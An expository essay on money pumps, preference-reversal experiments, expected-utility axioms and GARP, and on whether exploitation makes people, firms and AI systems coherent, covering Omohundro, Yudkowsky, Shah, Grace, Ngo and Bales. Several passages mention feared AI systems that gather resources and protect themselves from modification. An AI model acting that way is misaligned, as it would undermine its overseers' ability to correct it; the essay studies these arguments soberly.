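# Does being exploited make agents' preferences coherent?

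## Preference reversals, money pumps and what coherence means

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how a consistent agent chooses when it is uncertain about the outcomes of its choices. An agent is anything that makes choices, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. People often choose in ways that do not fit the theory. One long-standing argument against doing so is that inconsistent preferences can lead to a certain loss of money. Somebody offers them a series of trades, they willingly accept each one, and they end up where they began but with less cash. Economists and philosophers call such a series a money pump.

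Some writers argue that if inconsistency leads to losses, agents that face traders, competitors or demanding owners will end up consistent, and so will very capable AI systems. This prediction is partly empirical, and much of the evidence on it comes from preference reversals, an odd pattern in how people treat gambles.

### A money pump with two bets

One gamble gives a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4 and a 1 in 36 chance of losing $1. Another gives an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16 and a 25 in 36 chance of losing $1.50. Researchers call the safer gamble a P-bet, because its attraction is the high probability of winning, and the riskier one a $-bet, because its attraction is the size of the prize. Both pay almost the same on average, about $3.85 a play.

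Suppose a person would rather play the P-bet than the $-bet, but values the P-bet at $3 and the $-bet at $5. Braga (2003) uses these prices in *Preference Reversal*, a review of the research, to illustrate the conflict. An experimenter who owns both bets can make money from this person without anyone spinning the wheel. The experimenter sells them the $-bet for $5, swaps it for the P-bet, which they prefer, and then buys the P-bet back for $3. The experimenter now has both bets again and $2 of the person's money. If the person's preferences have not changed, they should be willing to repeat the trades.

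The psychologists Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) set out this same series of trades in a footnote to *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*. Whatever the two prices are, the person loses the difference between them on every round. The preferences behind these trades form a circle, in which the $-bet is as good as $5, $5 is better than $3, $3 is as good as the P-bet, and the P-bet is better than the $-bet.

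Money pumps don't require gambles. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, retells an example from 1955 about a professor choosing among three contracts. The full professorship pays $5,000, the associate post $5,500 and the assistant post $6,000. The professor prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, because a step of rank outweighs $500, but prefers assistant to full, because $1,000 outweighs two steps. A corrupt dean who knows this can charge the professor $20 for each swap from full to assistant, then to associate, then back to full. The professor ends up with the original contract and $60 poorer.

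An obvious reply is that a professor who foresaw the whole scheme would refuse the first swap. Gustafsson agrees that foresight defeats this simple version and builds others meant to exploit people who look ahead.

### Expected utility and its axioms

The theory that the pumped person offends against has a short formula. Let a gamble have possible outcomes o₁, o₂ and so on, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and let u(o) be a number for how much the agent values outcome o. Then

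EU = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ)

and the agent prefers whichever gamble has the higher total. For the P-bet above, that is 35/36 times the utility of winning $4 plus 1/36 times the utility of losing $1. Utility need not be money. Someone may care much more about the first $4 than about the next $12, and then they can quite consistently take the P-bet.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* uses three holidays to explain where utility numbers come from. Suppose you like Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and we assign 0 to Amsterdam and 1 to Cardiff. To find Bangkok's value, we look for a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam that you would like exactly as much as a certain trip to Bangkok. If that lottery gives you a three-quarters chance of Cardiff, Bangkok gets 0.75. The 0 and 1 are arbitrary, like the zero point of a thermometer, but once they are fixed,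 Bangkok's value follows from your preferences.

This procedure works only if your preferences are orderly enough, and four axioms spell out what orderly means.

- Completeness: for any two options, you prefer one of them or you are indifferent. You never simply fail to compare.
- Transitivity: if you like Cardiff at least as much as Bangkok, and Bangkok at least as much as Amsterdam, you like Cardiff at least as much as Amsterdam.
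- Continuity: if Bangkok sits between the other two in your ranking, then a ticket with good enough odds of Cardiff rather than Amsterdam beats Bangkok, and a ticket with bad enough odds loses to it. No outcome is so good or so terrible that the odds stop mattering.
- Independence: if you prefer Cardiff to Bangkok, you also prefer a one-in-ten chance of Cardiff to a one-in-ten chance of Bangkok, provided that the other nine chances lead to the same thing in both cases.

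In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy conditions of this kind ranks gambles exactly as if it were computing the formula above with some utility function. Such a result is called a representation theorem. The agent need not actually do this calculation, because the theorem concerns only the pattern of its preferences. The theorem also does not restrict what the agent wants, so a miser and a saint can both satisfy all four axioms. Expected-utility coherence means having preferences that satisfy the axioms. This is a demanding standard because the axioms cover every pair of options the agent could face, including those that nobody will ever offer it.

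Some of the axioms are more compelling than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for instance, questions whether a reasonable person must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty. Money pumps also support some of the four axioms better than others. Gustafsson, who defends the axioms, finds only something close to a money pump for continuity, and other philosophers dispute the money pumps for other axioms too.

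### A weaker test: GARP

Economists can rarely see an agent's whole set of preferences, but they can see purchases and test them against the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP).

A hypothetical shopper has $10 to spend each week. In the first week, apples cost $1 and loaves cost $2, and the shopper buys two apples and four loaves. In the second week, the prices are swapped, and the shopper buys four apples and two loaves. The second basket would have cost only $8 in the first week, so the shopper presumably prefers the first basket. But the first basket would have cost only $8 in the second week, which suggests the opposite preference. If the shopper always prefers more food to less, no single ranking of baskets fits both choices.

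A set of purchases satisfies GARP when it contains no loop like this, of any length. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) surveys what follows when purchases satisfy GARP. The central result, which Sydney Afriat proved in 1967, is that the shopper could have been maximising a single well-behaved utility function throughout. Since real people are sometimes inconsistent, researchers usually report a score between 0 and 1 instead of a pass or a fail. The score is the fraction to which they would have to cut every budget to remove the contradictions. The shopper above gets 0.8, because if each week's budget were cut to $8, the basket the shopper turned down would no longer cost less than the budget.

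Maximising some utility function is a much looser requirement than maximising expected utility. Suppose a ticket that pays $10 if a fair coin lands heads costs $1, and a ticket that pays $10 if it lands tails costs $2. Somebody buys one heads ticket and two tails tickets for $5. Two heads tickets and one tails ticket would have given them the same chances of the same winnings for $4. They wasted a dollar, which no expected-utility maximiser who likes money would do. Yet the purchase passes GARP, because a single purchase cannot form a loop. The person could buy this way for years and still pass if the cause is a steady fondness for tails, because a stable utility function can describe that fondness.

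The gap is large in practice. In *Ever Since Allais*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2025) had students at two Californian universities divide a budget among three securities, each of which paid out in one of three equally likely events. Each student made 50 such choices at different prices. The researchers scored the choices in the way just described, first against GARP, then against GARP plus a ban on taking a gamble when a plainly better one is available (the heads-and-tails mistake), and then against expected utility. With 0.95 as the pass mark, 63.1% of the students passed for GARP, 28.0% for the intermediate standard and 16.1% for expected utility. So most of the students who counted as rational under GARP were not close to expected-utility coherence.

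Dembo and colleagues found that, for 85.1% of the students, the shortfall from perfect consistency to the intermediate standard was larger than the further shortfall to expected utility. Most of the loss therefore came before independence, the most controversial axiom, was imposed. This matters for any claim that an agent has become coherent, because a good GARP score is easier to achieve than consistency with expected utility, which is what the theorem is about.

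### The reversal experiments

Lichtenstein and Slovic expected reversals because they had noticed in earlier work that people's choices between gambles mostly followed the probabilities, while the prices they put on gambles mostly followed the amounts of money. It should therefore be possible to build pairs in which people choose one bet but put a higher price on the other. In their basic design, a participant sees pairs of bets, each with a P-bet and a $-bet that have nearly equal average payoffs, and picks the one they would rather play. Later the participant sees the same bets one at a time and names a price for each.

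Sellers often ask for more than they would accept, so experimenters usually elicit honest prices with a procedure that Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak published in 1964. The participant owns a bet and states the lowest price at which they would sell it. A random device then generates an offer. If the offer is at least as high as the stated price, the participant sells the bet and receives the offer, not the price they stated. If it is lower, they keep the bet and play it.

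Braga shows why honesty pays here with a bet that is worth exactly £3 to its owner. If the owner asks for £4 and the offer comes in at £3.50, they miss a sale they would have liked. If they ask for £2 and the offer is £2.50, they have to part with the bet for less than it is worth to them. Asking for £3 avoids both mistakes, and haggling is useless against a roulette wheel. (The argument does quietly assume the independence axiom, as Braga points out, so a person who breaks independence might state odd prices without having circular preferences.)

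Lichtenstein and Slovic ran three experiments. In the first, 173 male undergraduates made imaginary choices and named imaginary selling prices. In the second, students named the most they would pay to buy each bet. In the third, 14 men played for real money under the procedure just described, after long individual instructions. Each man went through the bets three times. Before the final round, the experimenter reminded him of his earlier answers and invited him to reconsider.

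A standard reversal is choosing the P-bet but pricing the $-bet higher. A non-standard reversal is choosing the $-bet but pricing the P-bet higher.

| Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiments | Standard reversals, share of all responses | Non-standard reversals, share of all responses | Standard reversals, share of P-bet choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary, selling prices | 42.5% | 3.1% | 83% |
| Imaginary, buying prices | 27.1% | 12.7% | 51% |
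| Real money, selling prices | 32.1% | 4.8% | 56% |

In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 men reversed every time they chose a P-bet. This lopsidedness matters because if people had one true ranking and only occasionally misreported it, their errors should run in both directions. Lichtenstein and Slovic showed that no rate of random error could produce their figures.

A real trader running the pump would probably make less profit than the selling prices suggest. The first step requires the person to buy the $-bet, and someone who would not sell it for less than $7 may not be willing to pay $7 for it. Sellers in the first experiment asked on average $3.56 more for a $-bet than its average payout, while buyers in the second offered less than the average payout. Reversals still occurred with buying prices, so the pump remains possible.

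Economists doubted this, and in 1979 David Grether and Charles Plott ran experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economics." They suspected that participants had too little at stake to think hard, or that their attitude to risk shifted as their winnings grew. So they paid one group a flat $7 and let the other play for real money, with only one randomly chosen decision counting so that winnings could not build up. Braga reports that 56% of P-bet choices conflicted with the stated prices in the flat-fee group, and 70% in the group with real incentives. Grether and Plott also tried asking for the sum that would leave people indifferent, without mentioning selling, in case the word prompted people to bargain. This made little difference, and they conceded that the effect was real.

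Other researchers reduced the rate of preference reversals but did not eliminate them. In Switzerland, Werner Pommerehne and colleagues multiplied the face value of the bets by a hundred. The bets were in play money, which determined each person's share of a real pot. The reversal rate was 45%, compared with 67% for the same pairs in Grether and Plott's study. Robert Reilly told people the average payoff of each bet, which also lowered the rate, though it stayed high. Lichtenstein and Slovic had by then found the same pattern among gamblers staking their own money in a Las Vegas casino.

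### Where the inconsistency lies

So a person who reverses seems to have circular preferences, but this inference relies on the prices they name as well as the choices they make. They may really prefer the $-bet to some sum of money, that sum to the P-bet, and the P-bet to the $-bet. Or their choices may be consistent, and the price they name for the $-bet may be higher than the bet is worth to them.

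Lichtenstein and Slovic favoured the second explanation. They thought that people asked for a dollar value start from the prize and adjust downwards for the chance of not winning it, but adjust too little. This barely affects the price of a P-bet, since a near-certain $4 needs hardly any adjustment, but it greatly inflates the price of a one-in-three chance of $16. Their second experiment supports this explanation. The more the $-bet's prize exceeded the P-bet's, the more likely people were to price the $-bet higher, but the size of the prize did not affect which bet they chose. The size of the possible loss affected their choices but not their prices. One participant, asked to defend a price, admitted forgetting about the odds.

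In 1990 Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman found a way to tell the two explanations apart. The person who priced the P-bet at $3 and the $-bet at $5 would also choose between each bet and a certain $4. If they take the $-bet over the $4, and the $4 over the P-bet, while still choosing the P-bet over the $-bet, their choices go in a circle (they are intransitive) and the prices are not to blame. If they take the $4 over the $-bet, they overpriced the $-bet. This diagnosis is possible only for reversals in which the certain sum falls between the two prices. Of those, about 10% came from intransitive choices and about two thirds from overpricing the $-bet, and most of the rest also involved a wrong price.

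Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, have reservations about that study. Its participants had an incentive to put their two prices in the right order but not to get the amounts right, so it is risky to call any of the prices too high. A fixed sum of money will reveal a circle only if it falls in the narrow range where that person's preferences are circular. People also answer the same question differently on different days. Loomes and Pogrebna calculate that among 100 people with orderly but wavering preferences, chance alone might easily produce a dozen circles in the usual direction and two or three in the other.

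Loomes and Pogrebna's own experiments avoid these problems by repeating questions. In one, 101 people chose between a 70% chance of £15 (the P-bet) and a 30% chance of £40 (the $-bet), and between each bet and nine guaranteed sums from £4 to £12. Each question about a guaranteed sum came up four times. The point at which someone switches from the bet to the cash shows what the bet is worth to them, without their having to state a price. By this measure, the typical value of the P-bet was a little over £9 and that of the $-bet was £7. People also chose the P-bet over the $-bet about 83% of the time, so their choices and values agreed. Across the experiments, reversals largely disappeared when Loomes and Pogrebna inferred values from choices, but returned in large numbers when the same people stated selling prices in the usual way. Unlike the 1990 study, they find that people overprice both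 bets, not just the $-bet, but they agree that intransitive choice is a minor cause of reversals.

Losses can therefore lead a person to stop a money pump without making their preferences coherent. The person who priced the $-bet at $5 can stop the pump by lowering that price to $3, raising the price of the P-bet to $5, or changing their mind about which bet they would rather play. These all look the same to the trader, whose profits stop in each case. But a person who has lowered the price of one $-bet may still start from the prize when pricing others, and so may overprice a new bet with a $40 prize. Their choices between bets, which were mostly orderly to begin with, may not have changed either, in which case any violations of the independence axiom will continue.

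### Four kinds of pressure and three results

"Exploitation" covers several processes that work quite differently, and the argument that it produces coherence tends to run them together.

A money pump is direct arbitrage, in which a trader notices an agent's inconsistency and profits from it. The agent has an opponent and a visible loss, which should make the lesson fairly easy to learn. Market feedback is more diffuse. The agent sees prices and the results of its trades, but perhaps nobody has noticed its inconsistency or is trying to profit from it. Under competitive selection, no agent has to learn anything. Agents that lose money have less to trade with or go out of business, so those that remain account for more of the trading. That could make a market more coherent even if no agent's preferences change. Software agents can also be repaired by their developers, who learn from the loss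 in the agent's place and alter it by training it further, giving it new instructions or blocking the trade that went wrong.

All four require the inconsistency to cause someone a loss, and it often may not. Lichtenstein and Slovic made this point about their own participants. People who use rough pricing methods save effort and usually get tolerable answers. They are betting that the world, unlike a psychology laboratory, has not been set up to take advantage of them.

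When one of these pressures does act, the result might be general coherence, in which the agent's preferences come to satisfy the axioms in all situations, including those where nobody ever exploited it. It might be local patching, in which the agent corrects the inconsistency that cost it money but keeps others. Or the agent's preferences might not change at all. This last result can be hard to recognise, because an agent can also stop losing money by refusing to trade, without changing its preferences. Distinguishing general coherence from local patching requires a test for transfer, meaning improved consistency on tasks in which the agent never lost anything.

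In 1971, Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 of the 14 men from their real-money experiment and tried to talk them out of their reversals. Six changed at least one answer after a little persuasion. Three changed only after the experimenter walked them through the money pump, and the other two refused to change. One participant conceded that there was "some inconsistency" between the two ways of judging a bet, but thought both were sound enough for gambling and said, "I wouldn't change them." The nine who changed were revising answers that the experimenter had just shown to be inconsistent, and nobody tested them afterwards on new bets.

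## The view that pressure makes agents coherent in general

Several writers expect that an agent under enough pressure will correct inconsistencies that have not harmed it as well as those that have. Some are worried about advanced AI, and others are economists defending the assumption that people and firms act rationally.

### The argument about AI

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the AI argument in his 2008 paper *The Basic AI Drives*, which tried to predict how very capable systems would behave whatever their designers built them to do. Omohundro starts from the fact that almost any goal takes resources. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro wrote that "Better outcomes can usually be achieved as more resources become available." A system that wastes resources therefore does worse by its own standards, and incoherent preferences can lead it to waste them.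 Omohundro's example is a traveller who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose, and so wastes a lot of time taking taxis between them.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky retells that example and develops the argument in Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. Combined, the two writers' versions go roughly as follows.

1. A capable AI system has goals, and pursuing them uses up money, time, energy or computing power.
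2. If the system's preferences violate the axioms of expected utility, it will sometimes spend these resources and get nothing it wants in return.
3. The system has a reason to notice this waste and to change itself so that the waste stops. If it does not, its developers may train the waste out of it, or choose a system that wastes less.
4. Mathematical results suggest that only an agent that acts like an expected-utility maximiser avoids this kind of waste altogether.
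5. So sufficiently capable systems will come to act as expected-utility maximisers.

(Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, credits both writers with inspiring a version of this argument, and then criticises it.)

In the money pumps described so far, someone else gains what the agent loses, but Yudkowsky also gives an example with no opponent. Robert, a hospital administrator, has $100 million to spend and wants only to save as many lives as possible. A liver transplant for one child costs $1 million. A dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three lives. If Robert pays for the transplant instead of ten dialysis machines, 29 more people die. In general, unless Robert's choices fit some single price per life, he could save more people by spending the same money differently. (Very large purchases complicate this a little.) Robert need never think of a price, and may find the idea repugnant.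 Every organisation with a budget faces a similar problem, so there could be pressure toward coherence even where nobody is trying to exploit anyone.

The Arbital essay extends the argument to risk with a puzzle adapted from the economist Maurice Allais. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. This violates independence, because each gamble in the second pair is a 50% chance of getting the corresponding option in the first.

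Suppose such a person faces a switch with two settings. A gives them a certain $1 million, and B gives them a 90% chance of $5 million. The switch starts at A, and a coin toss will decide whether they get to play. Before the toss, they are comparing a 50% chance of $1 million with a 45% chance of $5 million, so they pay a penny to move the switch to B. If they win the toss, they are comparing a certain $1 million with a 90% chance of $5 million, so they pay another penny to move the switch back to A. They lose money however the coin lands, and leaving the switch at A would have cost them nothing.

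Yudkowsky grants that these are illustrations, not proofs. The serious results include Abraham Wald's complete class theorem. Roughly, it shows that any rule for acting on observations either matches the choices of someone who starts with probabilities and updates them on the evidence, or does strictly worse than a rule of that kind. Yudkowsky puts most weight on the number of such results that point to expected utility. Rival theories of decision exist, but no comparable family of theorems supports any of them.

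None of this explains why an agent would repair more than the exploited preferences, since it can stop a money pump by changing a single price. But a system that can inspect and rewrite its own preferences might look for the cause of a loss and find that the same cause affects other preferences. It could then fix inconsistencies that nobody had exploited yet.

The variety of training may matter more. Developers often train AI systems by reinforcement learning, which means rewarding them for the results they get, and a system that keeps returning to where it started will get worse results at almost any task. A system that can do thousands of different tasks probably hasn't learned a separate fix for each. It is more likely to have learned some general way to avoid wasting effort, which would also help it with tasks outside its training.

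Yudkowsky does not claim that such systems would be perfectly coherent, since in complicated problems that takes more computation than any real system can do. But a machine much more capable than people may have removed every inconsistency people can find. People would not see any circular preferences that remained, and it may make sense for them to treat the machine's preferences as consistent. This qualification makes the conclusion more believable but also harder to check. The conclusion now concerns how a machine looks to weaker observers, so the machine need not satisfy the axioms in every situation. It also has little bearing on systems whose mistakes people can still find.

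Even with that qualification, it does not follow that an exploitable agent will become an expected-utility maximiser. *AI prediction case study 5*, an assessment of Omohundro's paper, objects that the theorem does not directly imply any such drive. It also suggests that an agent might have good reason to stay as it is. An expected-utility maximiser will sacrifice anything left out of its utility function for the smallest gain in what the function includes. An agent that does not understand its own values very well could permanently lose some of them by writing them down as a utility function, and might decide that occasional bad trades are less dangerous.

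*What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (AI Impacts, 2021) lists conditions that must hold before losses will make an agent reform itself. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, which could be hard if many preferences are involved. The likely loss must be large enough to deserve attention, and the agent must be able to change its own preferences. It must also treat the loss as a reason to change them. An agent with circular preferences liked every trade that cost it money, so it could conclude either that its preferences are faulty or that the loss was fine because it came from a series of improvements.

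### The economists' versions

Charles Plott and David Grether tried to discredit preference reversals but ended up confirming them. Plott later proposed a more hopeful account of people's mistakes, the discovered preference hypothesis, in *Rational Individual Behaviour in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). The hypothesis holds that people have consistent preferences but do not yet know what those preferences imply in an unfamiliar setting, and that they find out through practice and feedback.

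Plott describes three stages. In the first, inexperienced people act with a purpose but short-sightedly, and their choices contain a lot of randomness. In the second, after repeated decisions with something at stake, their choices settle down and begin to look like the maximisation of a stable set of preferences. In the third, they also take other people's rationality into account, which matters in markets and games, where the best move depends on what everyone else will do. The hypothesis would explain why reversals are so common in laboratories, since most students have never put a price on a $-bet before and so are still in the first stage.

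Plott's hypothesis supports general coherence only if people already have consistent preferences to discover, and the preferences they uncover through practice in one setting also govern their choices in others. Otherwise practice may only make people better at a particular task. Someone who has sold the same $-bet twenty times may learn what it sells for and stop overpricing it without learning anything about how they weigh risks. Even if people do discover their preferences, those preferences might not satisfy expected utility theory. A person could think about the Allais gambles for years and find that they do care about certainty. Their preferences would be stable and well understood but would still violate independence.

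Other economists relied on competitive selection. Armen Alchian, in *Uncertainty, Evolution and Economic Theory* (1950), imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where people will still be driving later, although none of the drivers planned it. Alchian thought markets sort firms in much the same way, so that firms that make a profit survive, however they came to make it.

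Milton Friedman used the idea in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953) to defend the assumption that firms maximise their returns. He argued that businesses may run on habit or luck, but those that happen to behave like maximisers gain resources and expand, while the rest shrink unless they get outside support.

Alchian was careful about how much this delivers. A firm needs positive profits to survive, not the highest possible profits, so one with a good location or a popular product can afford a fair amount of inconsistency. Selection will produce general coherence only if incoherence costs enough to matter beside luck and skill, and if firms keep the same habits long enough for the market to weed out the bad ones. The market must also test a wide range of their preferences. A baker who prices bread consistently may do well for decades and still be an easy mark for a money pump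 involving lottery tickets, because lottery tickets never come up in the bakery. (Economists have since built formal models of when incoherent traders disappear from a market, and have run tests.)

### Does coherence rule anything out?

All these arguments assume that coherent agents behave differently from incoherent ones. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, argues that without further assumptions they do not. Take any agent, and suppose you know what it would do after every possible history of the world. Now define a utility function over histories h and actions a:

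U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The agent earns the top score at every step by doing what it was going to do anyway, so it maximises utility whatever it does. Shah's examples include a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with the letter A. Neither seems to want anything, and there is no particular way to exploit either.

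The construction works because it treats whole histories as outcomes. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, explains this with a trip to Paris. A traveller pays to fly there, pays again to fly home, and ends up in the same place with less money. The airline has not exploited them, because they wanted to spend time in Paris. If people can care about entire histories, anyone who falls for a money pump might have wanted to make that series of trades.

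Shah agrees that nobody would build the twitching robot, but that is a fact about people who build machines and does not follow from the theorems. Omohundro defined an AI as a system that has goals and tries to accomplish them by acting in the world, so he assumed goals from the start. This matters because people who worry about AI mostly fear systems that pursue goals, and that gather resources and protect themselves from modification along the way. A system that maximises utility only in the sense that the twitching robot does need not do any of that.

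Shah's objection also affects how to interpret experiments, because an experimenter who reports that someone has become more coherent must assume something about what that person cares about. The experiments with P-bets and $-bets rely on the mild assumption that people care about money and about which gamble they play, and don't get much pleasure from selling a bet and buying it back.

Katja Grace, who also wrote the AI Impacts summary, accepts Shah's construction but thinks that coherence arguments can make some behaviour less likely without ruling any out. Coherence depends on the preferences and beliefs an agent actually has, so an agent isn't coherent just because an outsider can invent a utility function for it.

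Grace imagines a software assistant buying a gym membership. It offers $5 a week, then agrees to pay $7 for a version with morning classes, then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It has agreed to pay $6 for something no better than it could have had for $5. The assistant could just have wanted that exact sequence of deals, but if it has separate preferences for having a membership, having a better one and keeping the money, and weighs them differently in each comparison, it is giving away money it would rather keep. That gives both the assistant and whoever is paying for the gym a reason to change how it weighs them.

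Grace also expects an agent that becomes coherent under this pressure to resemble its old self with less internal conflict. If it used to waver between valuing a red ball at ten blue balls and at fifteen, it will more probably settle on twelve than come to value some peculiar sequence of ball purchases. It then no longer works against itself, so it gets more of the balls it wants. Grace therefore thinks that a force toward coherence is also a force toward goal-directed behaviour.

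Pressure from an agent's owner may work differently from exploitation. An agent that pays more for red balls on Tuesdays is not incoherent, since it may simply like Tuesday balls better. But if it pays $15 for a red ball because it is Tuesday, and its owner would refuse to pay $13, the owner has a reason to alter it. Grace treats this as much the same kind of pressure, but the owner is trying to make the agent's preferences match their own, so the agent will become more coherent only if the owner is more coherent than it is.

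Grace does not know how strong any of these forces are. Humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent and still make incoherent choices in the Allais gambles. AI Impacts acknowledges that the force may often be too weak to matter.

### Ngo's and Shah's replies

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected in the comments on Grace's post that nobody knows what it means for a real agent to be an expected-utility maximiser. A definition based only on behaviour fits any behaviour, as Shah had shown. Grace appeals to internal preferences instead, but explains them only in a tentative footnote. It suggests that a preference is whatever tends to produce actions favouring some outcomes over others, which again defines preferences by behaviour.

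Ngo compares utility to the health points of a video game character, who dies when the points run out. Somebody could prove theorems about health points, and real people do die if they take enough damage, but it does not follow that real people have health points. Another commenter, Daniel Kokotajlo, replied that a points system doctors could use to decide whom to treat first would be a great advance, even if nobody had defined "damage". Ngo agreed about that use, but would not want anyone to design an artificial liver by maximizing its health points.

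In the reversal experiments, people's choices and stated prices imply different values for the same bet, so someone could reasonably ask which is the real preference. But Ngo's objection seems less damaging to a test of whether pressure changes anything, because a researcher can compare the same measurements before and after the pressure without settling what a preference is.

Shah replied that Grace had misunderstood what Shah was arguing against. Shah accepts that an agent that cares about reasonably simple things does best by valuing them consistently, but denies that a superintelligent system must care about anything merely because it is intelligent. Shah thought it was at best questionable whether GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, cared about things.

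Grace then suggested separating agents that weakly have goals from agents that strongly have them. An agent weakly has goals if some drive toward something affects its decisions at least some of the time. It strongly has goals if it pursues outcomes consistently and effectively. With that distinction, the two mostly agreed that pressure toward coherence can turn weak goals into strong ones, though neither knew how powerful that pressure was. Shah doubted the earlier step, from being intelligent to having even weak goals.

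People who gamble for money clearly have at least weak goals, and AI agents trained to complete tasks very plausibly do too. For such agents, Shah's objection is compatible with a tendency toward coherence, though the strength of that tendency is unknown.

### What the view predicts

If the tendency is strong enough to matter, losing money through one inconsistency should also reduce others. Suppose a person has lost money by overpricing a $-bet and has stopped doing it. If they also price other $-bets more sensibly, that is only weak evidence, because the same pricing habit causes all those mistakes. Better evidence would be a change in inconsistencies that have never cost them money. They should be less willing to pay for pointless flips of Yudkowsky's switch, and when they buy tickets on a fair coin, they should waste less money on the side that costs more. Similarly, if an AI agent paid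 to end up back where it started and its developers retrained it, it should become more consistent in how it handles risk, even if the retraining involved no gambles.

When a market ruins traders who overprice $-bets, selection will leave traders who are more consistent in other ways only if people who avoid one kind of inconsistency tend to avoid the others.

Neither Yudkowsky nor Grace expects agents to become perfectly coherent, so a few remaining inconsistencies would be weak evidence against their view. The evidence would be much stronger if agents that had lost heavily through one kind of inconsistency corrected it but kept violating the other axioms as often as before.

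## The view that pressure repairs only the errors that cost something

According to a rival view, agents correct the inconsistencies that cost them money and keep the rest, because only a loss gives them a reason to change and most inconsistencies never lead to one. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, turned this idea into a model of an auction.

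### An auction in which some mistakes are free

Like Plott, the three economists suppose that people have consistent preferences underneath their mistakes, and they ask how a market could bring those preferences out. After each round of a repeated auction, a trader learns the price and whether they traded, so they can discover a mistake only if it cost them something. The market discipline hypothesis is that traders correct the errors that cost them something in earlier rounds. It predicts no particular change in their other errors.

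Suppose five people bid at an auction for two copies of a bet. The two highest bidders get one copy each, and both pay the third-highest bid. Since buyers don't pay their own bids, everyone does best to bid exactly what the bet is worth to them. In the first round only Cal does this, and the price is £5.

| Trader | Worth to them | Bid | Result at £5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | £7 | £9 | Buys and gains £2 |
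| Ben | £4 | £6 | Buys and loses £1 |
| Cal | £5 | £5 | Does not buy, misses nothing |
| Dee | £1 | £3 | Does not buy, misses nothing |
| Eve | £3 | £1 | Does not buy, misses nothing |

Ann, Ben and Dee all bid £2 too much, but only Ben is worse off as a result. Ann would still have bought at £5 with an honest bid of £7, and Dee's bid was too low to win. Eve bid £2 too little, but she would not have wanted the bet at £5 anyway. So only Ben has a reason to change how he bids.

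If Ben bids £4 in the next round, the price falls to £4, Ann and Cal buy, and nobody regrets anything. Loomes and colleagues call this an equilibrium, because no bid leads to a costly error. The five could repeat the round for ever, with Ann and Dee still bidding £2 too much and Eve £2 too little.

Yet £4 is what the price would have been if everyone had bid honestly. Losses have corrected the marginal bid, which sets the price, but not the others. Even that correction may be rough, since Ben could have stopped at £4.50 and again nobody would have had a reason to change. Three of the five traders are still wrong, but an economist who looked only at prices would see a rational market.

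Dee's and Eve's errors are free only while the competing bids stay the same. If Ann and Ben leave and two newcomers bid £2 and 50p, the price drops to £2. Dee then pays £2 for a bet worth £1, and Eve misses the chance to buy a bet worth £3 for £2.

The model assumes that Ben knows the bet is worth £4. But someone who overprices a $-bet because they started from the prize may have no other figure in mind, in which case paying too much won't feel like a mistake. That may be why repeated trading in Loomes and colleagues' accompanying experiment narrowed the gap between people's buying and selling prices but did little to reduce preference reversals.

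### Why a capable AI might stay exploitable

The philosopher Adam Bales applies similar reasoning to advanced AI. The argument that such systems will maximise expected utility assumes that nobody will be able to exploit them. Bales agrees that developers' efforts to make AI competent will also make it less exploitable, but he argues that complete immunity has smaller benefits and greater drawbacks than it seems to.

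Bales begins with company boards. Intense competition between firms ought to weed out bad ways of making decisions, yet many boards decide by majority vote. Suppose a board has three directors. Alice and Bob prefer plan X to plan Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Each director's ranking can be consistent, but the board's majority preferences are circular. Bales infers that firms keep voting either because circular preferences do them little harm or because voting has advantages that make up for the harm.

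Another possible explanation is that circular majorities hardly ever occur. *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (2025) examined 253 electoral polls in 59 countries and found no robust evidence of a circular majority in any of them. If boards are similar, we can learn little from their survival about whether a competitive organisation can survive while being exploitable. But electoral polls may be a poor guide to a board with money to divide and a chair who decides what to put to the vote.

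Charles Plott, the economist who proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, and Michael Levine belonged to a large flying club that was about to vote on which aircraft to own, and they had a chance to shape the agenda. They concluded in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) that in some circumstances a person can control a group's decision by controlling only its agenda.

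*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with four policies, here called A to D. The chair likes D best, then C, B and A. The three voters rank them as follows.

- Voter 1: A, D, C, B
- Voter 2: C, B, A, D
- Voter 3: B, A, D, C

The group starts with A. The chair proposes B, which voters 2 and 3 prefer to A. Then the chair proposes C, which voters 1 and 2 prefer to B, and finally D, which voters 1 and 3 prefer to C. The group ends up with D, which all three voters like less than A.

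Voters who foresee this still can't prevent it if there are three rounds and the chair can choose each proposal after seeing the previous vote. If they reject B in the first round, the chair can use the two remaining proposals to move the group from A to B and then to C. So the first vote is a choice between ending at D and ending at C, and two of the three voters prefer D.

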